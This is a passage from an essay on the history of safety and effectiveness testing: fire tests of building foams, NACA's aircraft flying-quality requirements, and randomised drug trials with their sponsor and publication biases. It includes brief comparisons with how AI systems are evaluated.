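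Several experiments support this account. When Canadian researchers laid aluminium foil on the tunnel floor to reflect heat back at a foam, its flame reached 8 feet instead of 6. With low-rated materials, a 3-foot sample gave nearly the same flame distance as a 24-foot one. Parker concluded that testers had been measuring a lengthened burner flame rather than a fire travelling over the surface. He also found that oxygen near the tunnel floor had barely fallen and that changing the airflow made little difference, which counted against the popular explanation that the flame ran out of oxygen. Still, he offered his model as a hypothesis, and its predictions fit only roughly.

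The formula was difficult to repair. The 1976 revision removed an awkward jump in the scores but did nothing about foams. Canada adopted a separate formula for foams that divided the greatest distance the flame traveled by the time it took to get there. This was a clear improvement, but a flame approaches its final position slowly, so someone has to decide when it has arrived. In two of three runs on one foam, the flame's slow final advance made the score misleadingly low. Parker thought the tunnel remained useful for conventional materials but should not be used for "innovative materials for which no documented fire experience exists". Builders most need a test for those materials. AI evaluators are in a similar position when they use a benchmark that worked on earlier models to test a new kind of model.

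### A complaint and a research fund

The plastics industry did not concede that it had a special problem. In a 1972 report written at the Stanford Research Institute for the industry's trade association, the Society of the Plastics Industry, Anyos argued that plastics were no exceptional danger to life.

In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, issued a complaint against plastics manufacturers, their trade association and ASTM. The FTC accused them of promoting foams as self-extinguishing or non-burning based on tests that did not reflect real fires. The trade press covered the complaint in articles such as Materials Engineering's *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973). ASTM was an unusual target because it sold no foam, but architects and building officials trusted the ratings partly because ASTM's name was on the test.

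Twenty-five manufacturers settled in 1974 through a consent order, accepting obligations without admitting that they had broken the law. *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (Building Official and Code Administrator, 1974) reported that they had to warn users of the hazard. The settlement also required a disclaimer about flame-spread ratings, and UMTA, the federal transit agency, mentions this disclaimer in its recommended fire-safety practices. The manufacturers had to pay for research as well, with the sum usually given as $5 million over five years.

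The money went to the Products Research Committee, an independent charitable trust whose members came from industry, testing agencies, government and universities. John Lyons, the chemist who led fire research at NBS, chaired it. The committee set out to learn why the existing tests had failed, whether they could be fixed, and whether foams needed new ones. It funded work at several organisations, including a 1978 contract that gave the Georgia Institute of Technology $37,908 to study the smoke and gases from building fires. Zinn directed that contract (*Investigation of the Properties of the Combustion Products Generated by Building Fires*, 1978), which listed the committee's address as care of Lyons at NBS.

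Under this arrangement, companies with a stake in the answer paid for the research but could not choose the questions alone. Conflicts of interest remained, because the chairman worked at NBS, which received some of the grants, and manufacturers had seats on the committee. But the committee published a 213-page final report in 1980, which anyone could get free from NBS, according to Robertson (1981) in *Fire research on cellular plastics*.

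The committee's research found that the heat an enclosed room sends back to its own surfaces is a critical factor in how a fire grows. Building codes changed to require that builders either cover foam with a safer material or use foam that had passed a fire test in a standard room. A team at the University of California developed the room test with a grant from NBS.

The International Building Code, the model for most American building rules, still sets limits on tunnel test scores for wall and ceiling finishes, according to ICC NTA's *surface burning characteristics of building materials*. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Surface Burning Characteristics of Building Materials* now warns that the method does not measure how nearby combustible walls and ceilings make flames spread faster.

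### Measuring heat by the oxygen a fire uses

A room test is a good guide to what happens in a room, but it is expensive. Fire researchers wanted a small test that measured a basic property of a material, and by the end of the 1970s the NBS group considered the rate of heat release one of the most important.

Heat is hard to measure directly because it escapes. In a tunnel lined with asbestos board, NBS researchers found that about half the energy from the gas burner went into the surrounding surfaces, where a thermometer in the exhaust would not detect it. Oxygen is easier to account for, and most common fuels give off about 13.1 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of oxygen they consume, though the heat per kilogram of fuel varies widely. The British scientist W. M. Thornton had published the underlying regularity in 1917. Clayton Huggett, a chemist at NBS, later checked it for the materials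 that burn in buildings and found that it generally held to within about 5 percent.

So a laboratory can burn a sample under a hood, draw all the smoke into a duct, and measure how much oxygen is missing from the air. Suppose the fire uses 10 grams of oxygen a second. Since 13.1 megajoules per kilogram is the same as 13.1 kilojoules per gram, the fire gives off

10 grams per second × 13.1 kilojoules per gram = 131 kilojoules per second

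or 131 kilowatts. That is about two-thirds more than the gas burner in the NBS room tests. If the fire burns incompletely and produces much carbon monoxide, the laboratory has to correct the figure.

Parker had tried this in 1974 in UL's tunnel, with equipment he later called primitive. By 1978 the chemists at NBS had shown the method was sound, and Parker helped the California team build it into the standard room test.

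In 1982 Vytenis Babrauskas and his colleagues at NBS described a bench-top version, the cone calorimeter. It is named after its cone-shaped electric heater, which radiates heat onto a sample 10 centimetres square. A spark ignites the vapours, a scale records the sample's weight loss, and an analyser in the duct measures the oxygen. The operator can set the heater to imitate a small fire nearby or a room close to flashover. This dealt with a central weakness of the tunnel, which exposed every material to much the same conditions. ASTM adopted the cone calorimeter as a standard in 1990, and the International Organization for Standardization followed in 1993 with ISO 5660.

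Testers could measure a material's heat release and still misjudge its danger. NBS had built an earlier heat-release calorimeter by 1972, but Parker noted that it would have given no sign that the foam rated 22 was dangerous. He was also unsure how much outside heat a tester should apply, and whether the peak or the average output mattered more. In the joint tests with Canada, a quarter-scale model of the room predicted the time to flashover best. The cone calorimeter gave engineers a sound measurement, but they still had to work out what it meant for a particular building.

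### How much depended on public money

UL's early success counts against the strongest version of the claim, that sound safety tests cannot develop without public research. Insurers wanted fewer fires, manufacturers wanted UL's approval, and together they supported a testing system that worked for decades. The tunnel was a reasonable test for the materials its designers knew.

Private testers were slower to deal with a new material. Insurers learn from losses, as the boiler insurers did, and foam had not yet caused many. UL earned fees from the companies whose products it tested, and its index was written into law through building codes, so a different test would have upset many people. These are guesses about motive, but UL published its room fire tests two years after the FTC's complaint, which gives them some support.

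The federal government was funding work on the problem before anyone compelled the industry to pay for research. NBS was measuring heat release by 1972. The National Science Foundation was spending about $2 million a year on fire research, mostly at universities, and Congress moved that programme to NBS in 1975. The industry's $5 million came to about half as much per year. NBS also had a fire centre with 110 federal employees. Research that the manufacturers paid for helped to explain why the tunnel had failed, but taxpayers supported most of the people who developed the new measurement.

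Someone else might have done it. The fire laboratory at Factory Mutual, a group of insurance companies, built a rival apparatus for measuring heat release in the same decade, though some of its work with Harvard was part of the federal grant programme. Any private laboratory could have based a fire test on Thornton's rule, which had been in print for more than fifty years, but good enough oxygen analysers may have come only late in that period.

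Britain faced a similar problem with foam furniture and also turned to the state. Its government sponsored a three-year study by the Rubber and Plastics Research Association, directed by the public Fire Research Station. The study found that modern foam furniture was easier to ignite than traditional furniture. In May 1976, a minister told Parliament that controls on furniture would not be practicable until suitable fire tests existed (Hansard, 1976).

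Without public research, insurers would probably have found a better test eventually, after more fires. Public money most likely brought it sooner and made it available to everyone. Research funding could not have replaced the FTC's complaint, which made a misleading score costly to the companies that had profited from it. Those companies then paid for research they had shown little sign of wanting.

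## How pilots' opinions became measured requirements for aircraft

Fire researchers could check a test against a burning room. Aircraft handling was harder to test, because good handling was a feeling that pilots often couldn't explain. A designer can't build to a pilot's remark that an aircraft is pleasant to fly, and a buyer can't enforce it in a contract. Between about 1918 and 1943, American engineers replaced many such remarks with requirements that anyone with the right instruments could check. A chapter of Vincenti's *What engineers know and how they know it* (1990) describes how they did it.

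Most of the work took place at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, which belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). Congress created NACA in 1915 to direct the scientific study of flight, and it later became NASA. The President appointed the committee's members, who served without pay. By 1940 they included the chiefs of Army and Navy aviation, the director of the National Bureau of Standards and Orville Wright.

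### How much stability is enough?

An aircraft is stable if it returns to steady flight by itself after a gust disturbs it. A stable aircraft is harder to manoeuvre because it tends to keep doing what it is doing. In an earlier article for Invention & Technology, *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable*, Vincenti compares the aircraft with a bicycle. Training wheels make a bicycle stable, but they get in the way of a child who has learned to ride.

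In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published a full analysis of how an aircraft moves after a disturbance. Few designers could follow his mathematics, but it guided wind-tunnel experiments at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1912 and 1913, and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experimenters could measure how stable a design was but had no way to find out how stable it should be. Two of the British researchers, Leonard Bairstow and Melvill Jones, reported a general view that a machine should be "stable, but not too stable".

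Flying experience didn't settle whether aircraft should be stable. The Sopwith Camel, a successful British fighter of the First World War, was unstable, and so was the Curtiss Jenny, in which thousands of Americans learned to fly.

NACA's staff began measuring aircraft in flight at Langley in the summer of 1919. Warner and Norton (1920), in *Preliminary Report on Free Flight Tests*, compared the results with predictions from wind-tunnel models and studied the forces a pilot had to apply to keep an aircraft balanced. NACA sent out copies of its reports on request, according to Aviation Week (1920), which also printed a synopsis of this one.

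After two years of such flights, Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen concluded that a pilot generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one. If the controls were light, he was equally satisfied with either. This finding was awkward for engineers who had spent a decade studying stability, but it also suggested that the force on the controls mattered a great deal.

Pilots' opinions then changed because flying changed. Flights grew longer and more tiring, landing speeds rose, and pilots flew more often in cloud, relying on instruments. They also had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. By 1935 Kelly Johnson, a designer at Lockheed, wrote that the reasons for stability were "more or less obvious". The opinions pilots held in 1921 had suited the flying they did then, but were now out of date.

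### A draft for an airliner

In the 1930s Edward Warner, who had worked on the 1919 flights, consulted for the Douglas Aircraft Company on the DC-4, a large four-engined airliner. Hewitt Phillips, who spent his career at Langley, credits him with the first American attempt to write down requirements for flying qualities (Phillips (1998), in *Journey in Aeronautical Research*). Warner asked airline pilots, researchers, and engineers from airlines and manufacturers what good handling consisted of and how to test for it, and he used their answers in the DC-4's specification. He was also a member of NACA's main committee, and he asked NACA to study the requirements in flight.

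The proposed requirements needed study because many of their numbers were little better than guesses. Hartley Soulé, a Langley engineer, called most of the proposed limits "quantitatively unreliable" in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1940), since nobody had enough data on which aircraft were satisfactory. In the autumn of 1937, he had tried out NACA's version of the list on a five-seat Stinson monoplane to learn whether instruments could measure each item precisely enough and whether the items captured the qualities that people cared about.

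NACA already had recorders for speed, acceleration, rotation and the position of the controls, but nothing suitable for measuring how hard the Stinson's pilot pushed and pulled them. For the rudder pedals, Soulé's team obtained a hydraulic gauge that the Bendix company had developed to measure the force on a car's brake pedal. They mounted it only on the right pedal, so the pilot had to perform every rudder-force test to the right. For the control wheel, they built their own device on the same principle.

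Soulé also tried ordinary cockpit instruments, so that organisations without NACA's recorders could run the tests. Nobody could read several moving dials at once, so the team filmed them with a small cine camera. The stopwatch was illegible on the film because its hands were too thin and its face was white.

One requirement concerned the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft climbs and loses speed, then descends and regains it. The draft called for each cycle to last at least 40 seconds, and for the swings to shrink to a fifth of their original size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were too short at every speed up to 140 miles per hour. But Soulé noted from earlier tests that designers had little control over the length of the cycle. By Phillips's rule of thumb, the cycle in seconds is about a quarter of the speed in miles per hour, so an aircraft would have to fly at least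 about 160 miles per hour to pass, and a slower one would fail however well it handled.

### Keeping the measures that matched pilots' opinions

Soulé's trial showed that most of the list was measurable, but someone still had to find out which measurements separated good aircraft from bad ones. Robert Gilruth, another Langley engineer, completed *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* in 1941, and NACA published it as a technical report in 1943. It drew on complete tests of 16 aircraft, ranging from light aircraft to the Boeing XB-15, a bomber with a 150-foot wingspan. The Army lent most of the aircraft, and private companies lent others at the request of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated civil aviation.

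Gilruth's team fitted each aircraft with recorders, and an experienced test pilot flew it through a fixed programme of manoeuvres. The engineers then compared the records with the pilots' opinions. If pilots consistently disliked aircraft on one side of some measured value and accepted those on the other, that value became a candidate for a requirement.

The rule for rolling shows what they were looking for. A pilot rolls an aircraft into a bank with the ailerons, hinged panels near the wingtips. A single minimum rate of roll would have been useless, because nobody expects a heavy bomber to roll like a fighter. Gilruth found that pilots were in effect judging the angle at which the wingtip cuts through the air as the aircraft rolls. In radians, this is approximately

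p × b / (2 × V)

where p is the rate of roll in radians per second, b is the wingspan in feet and V is the speed in feet per second. Among some 20 aircraft of various sizes, pilots were always dissatisfied with those that scored below 0.07, so Gilruth made 0.07 the minimum. At 300 feet per second, or about 205 miles per hour, a fighter with a 40-foot span has to roll at 60 degrees per second to reach it. A bomber with a 150-foot span needs only 16.

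In *Analysis and Prediction of Longitudinal Stability of Airplanes*, Gilruth and White looked for a measurable quantity that matched pilots' sense of stability in 15 aircraft. The closest match was how far the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, turned for each degree of change in the wing's angle to the airflow. Engineers could measure this in flight, and designers could check it in a wind tunnel before building the aircraft.

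Sometimes the evidence went against the engineers' expectations. When a pilot uses the ailerons fully and keeps the rudder still, the aircraft slips sideways. Gilruth limited this sideslip to 20 degrees at low speed. He admitted that the limit seemed surprisingly high, but he couldn't set it lower because so many satisfactory aircraft slipped nearly that far.

Gilruth dropped the requirement for the phugoid, an oscillation in an airplane's speed and altitude. *Flight measurements of dynamic longitudinal stability of several airplanes* (Soulé, 1936) had compared this motion with pilots' observations, and Gilruth reported that the motion had no correlation with how efficiently pilots could fly. Later tests confirmed this. The oscillation was so slow that pilots corrected it without noticing.

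He also left out spiral stability. If a pilot holds the controls still, almost any aircraft will gradually veer into a descending turn. Pilots correct this instinctively, and designers could have prevented it only by sacrificing qualities that pilots did notice.

The spiral is also a good reason not to rely on pilots' opinions alone. Pilots hardly notice the tendency while they can see the horizon or read their instruments competently, but someone with poor instrument skills who flies into cloud can do neither. Phillips writes that the resulting "graveyard spiral" has killed many pilots. Gilruth suggested that small fixed tabs on the ailerons might cure the problem, but Phillips calculated that friction in the controls would stop them from working. Without a practical remedy, it was reasonable to leave out a requirement on the spiral, but an aircraft could then meet all of Gilruth's requirements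 and still kill an inexperienced pilot. AI evaluators who check their scores against experts' ratings face a similar problem when the people most at risk are not experts.

Some requirements never became numbers. Gilruth wanted an unmistakable warning before a stall, in which the wing suddenly loses lift. He suggested that shaking or a heavier pull on the controls could provide it, but he did not specify how much shaking was enough. His report also omits the pilots' individual opinions, so readers could not tell how often the pilots disagreed.

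### Stick force per g

Phillips considered one of Gilruth's measures, stick force per g, very important for fighters. When an aircraft turns tightly or pulls out of a dive, its wings have to lift more than its weight, and the pilot feels heavier. Engineers measure this in g. In level flight the pilot feels 1 g, his ordinary weight, and at 6 g he feels six times as heavy. To turn more tightly he pulls harder on the stick, and the measure is

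stick force per g = pull in pounds / g added

If a pilot pulls on the stick with 30 pounds of force to go from 1 g to 6 g, an increase of 5 g, the stick force per g is 30 / 5 = 6 pounds per g. To measure it, a test pilot holds a series of steady turns while instruments record the pull and the acceleration. A level turn banked at 60 degrees adds 1 g, so it takes 6 pounds of pull in this aircraft.

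Gilruth's upper limit was 6 pounds per g for fighters and other lighter types, because pilots found anything above that heavy. For transports and heavy bombers it was 50 pounds per g, since their crews did not have to manoeuvre continually. He also set a lower limit for all aircraft. The pilot should have to pull steadily with at least 30 pounds of force to reach the greatest load allowed on the structure.

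If the stick force is too great, a pilot can't turn as tightly as his aircraft can, which could be fatal in combat or in a dive close to the ground. If it is too small, he can overload the wings by accident. Gilruth's limits for landing imply that a pilot could pull the stick with about 44 pounds of force using one hand. At 2 pounds per g, that pull would add 22 g, enough to tear the wings off a fighter.

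A fighter with a permitted load of 9 g can take 8 g more than the 1 g of level flight. To make the pilot pull at least 30 pounds to reach 9 g, the designer needed at least 30 / 8 pounds per g, or about 4. The upper limit was 6, which left fighter designers a narrow range in which reaching 9 g took between 30 and 48 pounds of pull. A pilot could still overload the aircraft, because 44 pounds is more than the 30-pound minimum, but was unlikely to pull that hard by accident.

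Gilruth also wanted the pull to rise in proportion to the acceleration, so that pilots could judge a turn by feel. The way the force varied with speed in straight flight mattered less. Phillips found that it mainly affected how tired pilots became on long flights.

### From a report to military and civil rules

A measure can fit the aircraft from which engineers derived it and fail on the next one. During the war, Langley was able to check Gilruth's requirements against the Hawker Hurricane and the Supermarine Spitfire, the British fighters of the Battle of Britain. Phillips reported that the results confirmed most of them. The Spitfire had the light elevator forces that pilots wanted in manoeuvres, although it had almost no margin of stability in pitch. Both fighters had heavy ailerons at high speed, which made them roll slowly, a serious fault in combat. Langley passed its findings to American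 manufacturers in conferences and preliminary reports, and much of the work to improve fighters focused on their ailerons.

The Air Force and Navy based their own requirements on Gilruth's, added stricter ones for combat and other military flying, and consulted Langley's researchers when revising them. Manufacturers selling aircraft to the services now had to meet numerical requirements instead of hoping that the services' pilots would like the result. American rules for small civil aircraft later also included a minimum pull for reaching the design load, though it varied with the aircraft's weight. *Airplane Stability and Control* (Abzug and Larrabee, 2002) traces flying-quality requirements from the American services to civil airworthiness rules and then to specifications used around the world.

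The knowledge also spread through teaching. From 1943 Phillips taught evening courses to new Langley staff, and NACA published his notes as *Appreciation and Prediction of Flying Qualities*. The Navy's test pilot school and MIT both used the notes.

In Britain, too, much of the research was publicly funded. The National Physical Laboratory had done the early wind-tunnel work, and S. B. Gates studied flying qualities at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aircraft research station.

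### What a manufacturer could not do alone

Langley's greatest advantage was that it could test competitors' aircraft. Its flight research hangar usually held 15 to 20 machines of all types, including the latest fighters and bombers. Boeing could have fitted recorders to its own aircraft and questioned its own pilots, but it would have had few designs to compare, and Lockheed had little reason to lend it a new one. Gilruth could find the 0.07 limit for rolling only because he had good and bad aircraft of many sizes. Neither he nor NACA sold aircraft, so manufacturers had less reason to distrust the results. Government testers later filled the same neutral role for makers of speech and face recognition systems.

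Langley also had mechanics, technicians, test pilots, and instruments that its staff had been improving since NACA's early days. It was able to take more than twenty years to get from the first flights to Gilruth's requirements, which is longer than most companies would wait for a result their rivals could also use.

NACA did not always use its time well. In one joint project, the Navy and NACA planned to fit a series of different tails to a single Brewster bomber. Phillips, who had to run the tests, thought engineers could have predicted the effects from existing knowledge. The last report came out in 1946, when the aircraft was long obsolete. Langley also never published a detailed study of a trainer with a dangerous stall, apparently because nobody could draw simple conclusions from it, though Phillips kept a draft and consulted it for years.

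Industry and the armed services did much more than supply aircraft. Warner was working for Douglas when he drafted the requirements, and airline pilots and engineers told him what to include. George Schairer of Boeing was the first to explain "snaking", a persistent small swing from side to side, and Langley then confirmed his explanation in flight. The services made Gilruth's findings conditions for buying aircraft. Vincenti's view of the longer argument over stability also applies here. He thought the knowledge could only have come from designers, researchers, pilots and instrument specialists working at the same time and learning from one another.

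Manufacturers and airlines had recognised the need before NACA took up the problem, and they might have paid for a joint laboratory, much as insurers had backed Underwriters Laboratories. But the Army owned most of the aircraft that Gilruth tested, and a private laboratory would have needed its permission to fly them. A laboratory that relied on airlines and their suppliers would probably have produced requirements for airliners first, and for fighters later or not at all. Britain doesn't provide a private comparison, because government laboratories did much of the work there too.

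This is stronger evidence for public funding than the history of boilers or fire tests, though much of what the government supplied was access to aircraft. Bryan's analysis of aircraft motion, the most theoretical research here, had a mixed effect. It helped engineers separate the slow phugoid from a quick pitching motion that Gilruth required designers to suppress. But it also drew attention to the phugoid and the spiral, and Gilruth needed flight tests and pilots' opinions to find out that he could leave both out of his requirements.

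## Drug trials, a public method that companies run

Pilots could tell NACA's engineers whether an aircraft handled well, but a patient who recovers after taking a drug can't tell a doctor whether the drug was responsible, because many sick people get better anyway. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers therefore assign patients at random to receive the treatment or to join a control group that doesn't, and then compare the results. With enough patients, random assignment tends to spread the old and the very ill evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the treatment. Uplift studies of AI use the same design.

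The best-known early example is a trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, which Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council (MRC) published in 1948. Albert Schatz, a doctoral student at Rutgers University in the United States, had isolated the drug in 1943, and the American pharmaceutical company Merck had developed it. According to *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998), Merck invested $3.5 million in a new factory in 1945, and the British government bought its first 50 kilograms of the drug for $320,000.

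### Why doctors could not choose who got streptomycin

Some forms of tuberculosis killed almost everyone who had them, so any recovery after streptomycin was convincing evidence that the drug worked. But Crofton (2004), who coordinated the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that patients often recovered from tuberculosis of the lungs without the drug, even when the disease was very advanced. To learn whether streptomycin helped these patients, the MRC needed a control group that received only the standard treatment, bed rest. Britain had too little streptomycin to treat everyone, which made it easier to justify withholding it from some patients.

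Researchers then usually formed groups by alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. This is fair if everyone keeps to it, but a doctor who knows that the next patient will go untreated may hold back someone he especially wants to help. Something similar had already happened in an MRC trial of a pneumonia serum. Matthews (2026) describes evidence that the doctors had deliberately put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reviewed that trial in December 1933. The MRC was publicly funded, but its secretary suppressed Hill's report because it was so damning, and would not release it even to the doctors who had run the trial.

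For the streptomycin trial, Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate list of assignments for each sex at each hospital. Each assignment was on a card, marked S for streptomycin or C for control, in a numbered, sealed envelope. The central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient as suitable, and then told the hospital which group the patient was in. Neither the doctors nor the trial's coordinator knew the order of the cards, so they could not steer a favoured patient towards the drug. The control patients did not know they were in a study, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow today.

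Basic research had already produced a good theoretical argument for using random numbers. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research institute, worked out that random allocation turns even the influences nobody has thought of into chance variation, and statisticians can calculate how large that variation is likely to be. But Hill adopted the method for a practical reason. Chalmers (2010), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers*, argues that Hill simply wanted to hide the next assignment from the doctors. Matthews agrees that Fisher's theory played no real part in the decision, though he thinks Hill underrated the theory.

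The trial had 55 patients in the streptomycin group and 52 in the control group. Within six months, 4 of the streptomycin patients and 14 of the controls had died. (Crofton gives 15 deaths among the controls, but the statistics in Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, fit only 14.) The death rates were therefore

4 / 55 = 7 percent with streptomycin

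14 / 52 = 27 percent with bed rest alone

Armitage calculates that the gap was 2.72 times the size that chance alone typically produces (its standard error). If streptomycin had done nothing, a gap this large would have appeared in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Patients given the drug also had better chest X-ray results, and the three specialists who graded the X-rays did not know which patients had received it.

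The advantage shrank over the following six months because the bacteria in many treated patients had become resistant to the drug. By Crofton's count, eight more streptomycin patients and nine more controls died in that period. Someone who looked only at the first six months would have overestimated what streptomycin could do on its own. Researchers soon found that combining it with a second drug worked far better and reduced resistance.

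### Whether it took a government

Other researchers had already used chance to allocate patients. In 1931 a team in Detroit divided 24 tuberculosis patients into two matched groups and flipped a coin to decide which group would get sanocrysin, a fashionable gold compound. The other group received distilled water and did better. By 1944 William Feldman and Corwin Hinshaw of the Mayo Clinic, a private hospital in Minnesota, were matching patients in pairs and tossing a coin for each pair. Yoshioka concludes that the MRC's trial was less novel than people usually suppose.

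Random numbers and envelopes also cost very little. The British government's larger contribution was its control of the drug. Officials received many requests for streptomycin, and for most patients the MRC's research was the only hope of getting it, so their doctors had to accept the MRC's rules. In the United States, researchers found it harder to maintain control groups once doctors could prescribe the drug freely. Large American trials still went ahead, and one of the biggest was also public. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* reports that the Veterans Administration's trials enrolled more than 7,000 people over eight years.

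Without the MRC, researchers would probably have arrived at the randomised trial within a few years, though perhaps without such careful concealment. The MRC's example didn't persuade everyone quickly either. The council went back to alternation in some later streptomycin trials, and Hill kept defending alternation in his widely used textbook until its 1955 edition.

### A charity pays for the polio trial

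Six years after the MRC published its results, an American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (later renamed the March of Dimes), paid for a far larger trial to test whether Jonas Salk's vaccine prevented polio. Meier's *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* puts the immediate direct costs at more than $5 million, and a newspaper history held by the Ann Arbor District Library (2005) puts the eventual bill at $7.5 million. The foundation had raised much of its money in small donations from ordinary people.

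The foundation first planned to vaccinate second-grade pupils whose parents agreed, and to compare them with the first and third grades at the same schools, according to Random Services. The results could have been biased, because parents who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and a doctor who knew that a child had been vaccinated might be slower to diagnose polio. Joseph Bell, a government epidemiologist who advised the foundation, wanted to assign children at random and give the control group an injection that contained no polio vaccine. So did Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who eventually ran the trial. Vaxopedia's *The 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* (2024) quotes an account of their views.

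According to PBS's *The day polio began losing its grip on America*, Francis set three conditions for taking the job: a placebo group at least as large as the vaccine group, a double-blind trial (in which neither families nor doctors know who has had the vaccine), and no interference from the foundation. In the end, some areas followed his design and others kept the foundation's. Meldrum (1998), in *A calculated risk*, counts 623,972 children who received vaccine or placebo and more than a million others whom the researchers only observed. The vaccine was 80 to 90 percent effective against paralytic polio.

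The results also showed a flaw in the foundation's plan. In the placebo areas, about 28 in every 100,000 vaccinated children developed polio, compared with 71 in the placebo group and 46 among children whose parents had refused to take part. The families who volunteered were evidently at greater risk, probably because they were better off. Children in cleaner homes were less likely to have been exposed to the virus as infants, when it usually did little harm. In the areas that used the foundation's plan, the control group included both kinds of family, so the difference between 25 cases per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 54 among the controls understated how well the vaccine worked.

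This is strong evidence that a rich enough charity can pay for a rigorous test, but weaker evidence that charities are independent. The foundation had paid for Salk's research and badly wanted the vaccine to succeed, and its own plan would have produced a less trustworthy result than the trial run on Francis's terms. The trial also drew on earlier public spending, because Francis had gained his experience by running influenza vaccine trials for the army during the Second World War. And the foundation was applying a method that others had devised to a disease that frightened nearly every parent in the country. A charity might find it much harder to raise money for research on testing methods.

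### Proof of effectiveness becomes a legal requirement

American law at first required much less of drug companies than Hill or Francis would have wanted. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew out of a government chemistry bureau that enforced the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and it took its present name in 1930. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938 after a company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent and killed about a hundred people. The act required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but not that it worked.

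In 1962 Congress added that requirement. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, while an FDA reviewer kept it off the American market. This was a safety disaster, but it led Congress to pass a bill that had grown out of hearings on overpriced and useless drugs. The law required companies to show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It did not mention random allocation, but the FDA's later rules and practice made the randomised trial the usual way to comply.

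The FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to help. By 1984 the review had covered about 3,400 products, and the FDA had judged roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. Manufacturers had sold these drugs for years while the randomised trial was already well known. Some companies may have sincerely believed in their products, but having a good method available had not been enough to make them use it.

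The amendments changed this by making trials profitable. Arrow's difficulty was that a firm cannot easily charge for information, but a drug company recovers the cost of a successful trial by selling the drug. Since 1962 companies have paid for and run most of the trials behind new American medicines. They follow rules they did not write, and FDA staff check the results.

### When the maker runs the test

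A company can follow the rules of a randomised trial and still tilt the result. For example, it can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or choose an outcome on which its drug is likely to do well. To find out how often this matters, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that they gathered 75 studies, covering more than 8,000 trials, that had compared trials sponsored by manufacturers with trials that had other funding.

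Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in every 100 independently funded trials reported that a product worked, about 76 in every 100 sponsored trials would. Differences in standard measures of trial quality, such as whether the researchers enrolling patients were kept from knowing which treatment each would get, did not explain the gap.

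More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Trials become highly cited partly because the treatment worked, so both figures are probably higher than for trials in general.

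Some of this has an innocent explanation. Companies spend money on drugs that already look promising, so their trials ought to succeed more often. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues got around this problem by comparing two accounts of the same trials, one in the FDA's files and the other in medical journals. Companies seeking approval had to report all their relevant trials to the FDA, but they could choose which ones to publish.

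*Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the team's study of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look successful, and 3 were published without that distortion. A doctor who read every paper would have seen positive results for 94 percent of the published trials, while the FDA had judged 51 percent of all 74 trials positive.

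The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner's team measured this as

effect size = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / spread of patients' scores

where the spread is the standard deviation. The FDA's records gave an average effect size of 0.31 and the journals gave 0.41, which is 32 percent higher.

Selective publication can produce an apparent benefit from nothing. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a useless drug, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. By luck, the number of extra patients who improve on the drug comes out as

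−9, −6, −3, −1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9

The average is zero, which is correct. If the company publishes only the best three trials, the average of the published results is (3 + 6 + 9) / 3 = 6. Doctors will conclude that the drug helps an extra six patients in every hundred, even though nobody has falsified a record or opened an envelope early. Random allocation protects the comparison inside each trial, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing which trials to publish. An AI company that runs many evaluations and publishes a few can mislead its readers in the same way.

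The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone in 2011. Its manufacturers had run seven trials of the kind that Turner's team studied, of which two succeeded and five failed. The FDA knew about all seven and approved the drug on the strength of the two successes. Journals published only those two. So even when a regulator has all the data, its standard may be lower than the public assumes, and the public may never see what the regulator saw.

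### Registering trials in advance

Governments and journals responded by making failed trials harder to hide. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered before starting. The number of registered trials rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress made registration mandatory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

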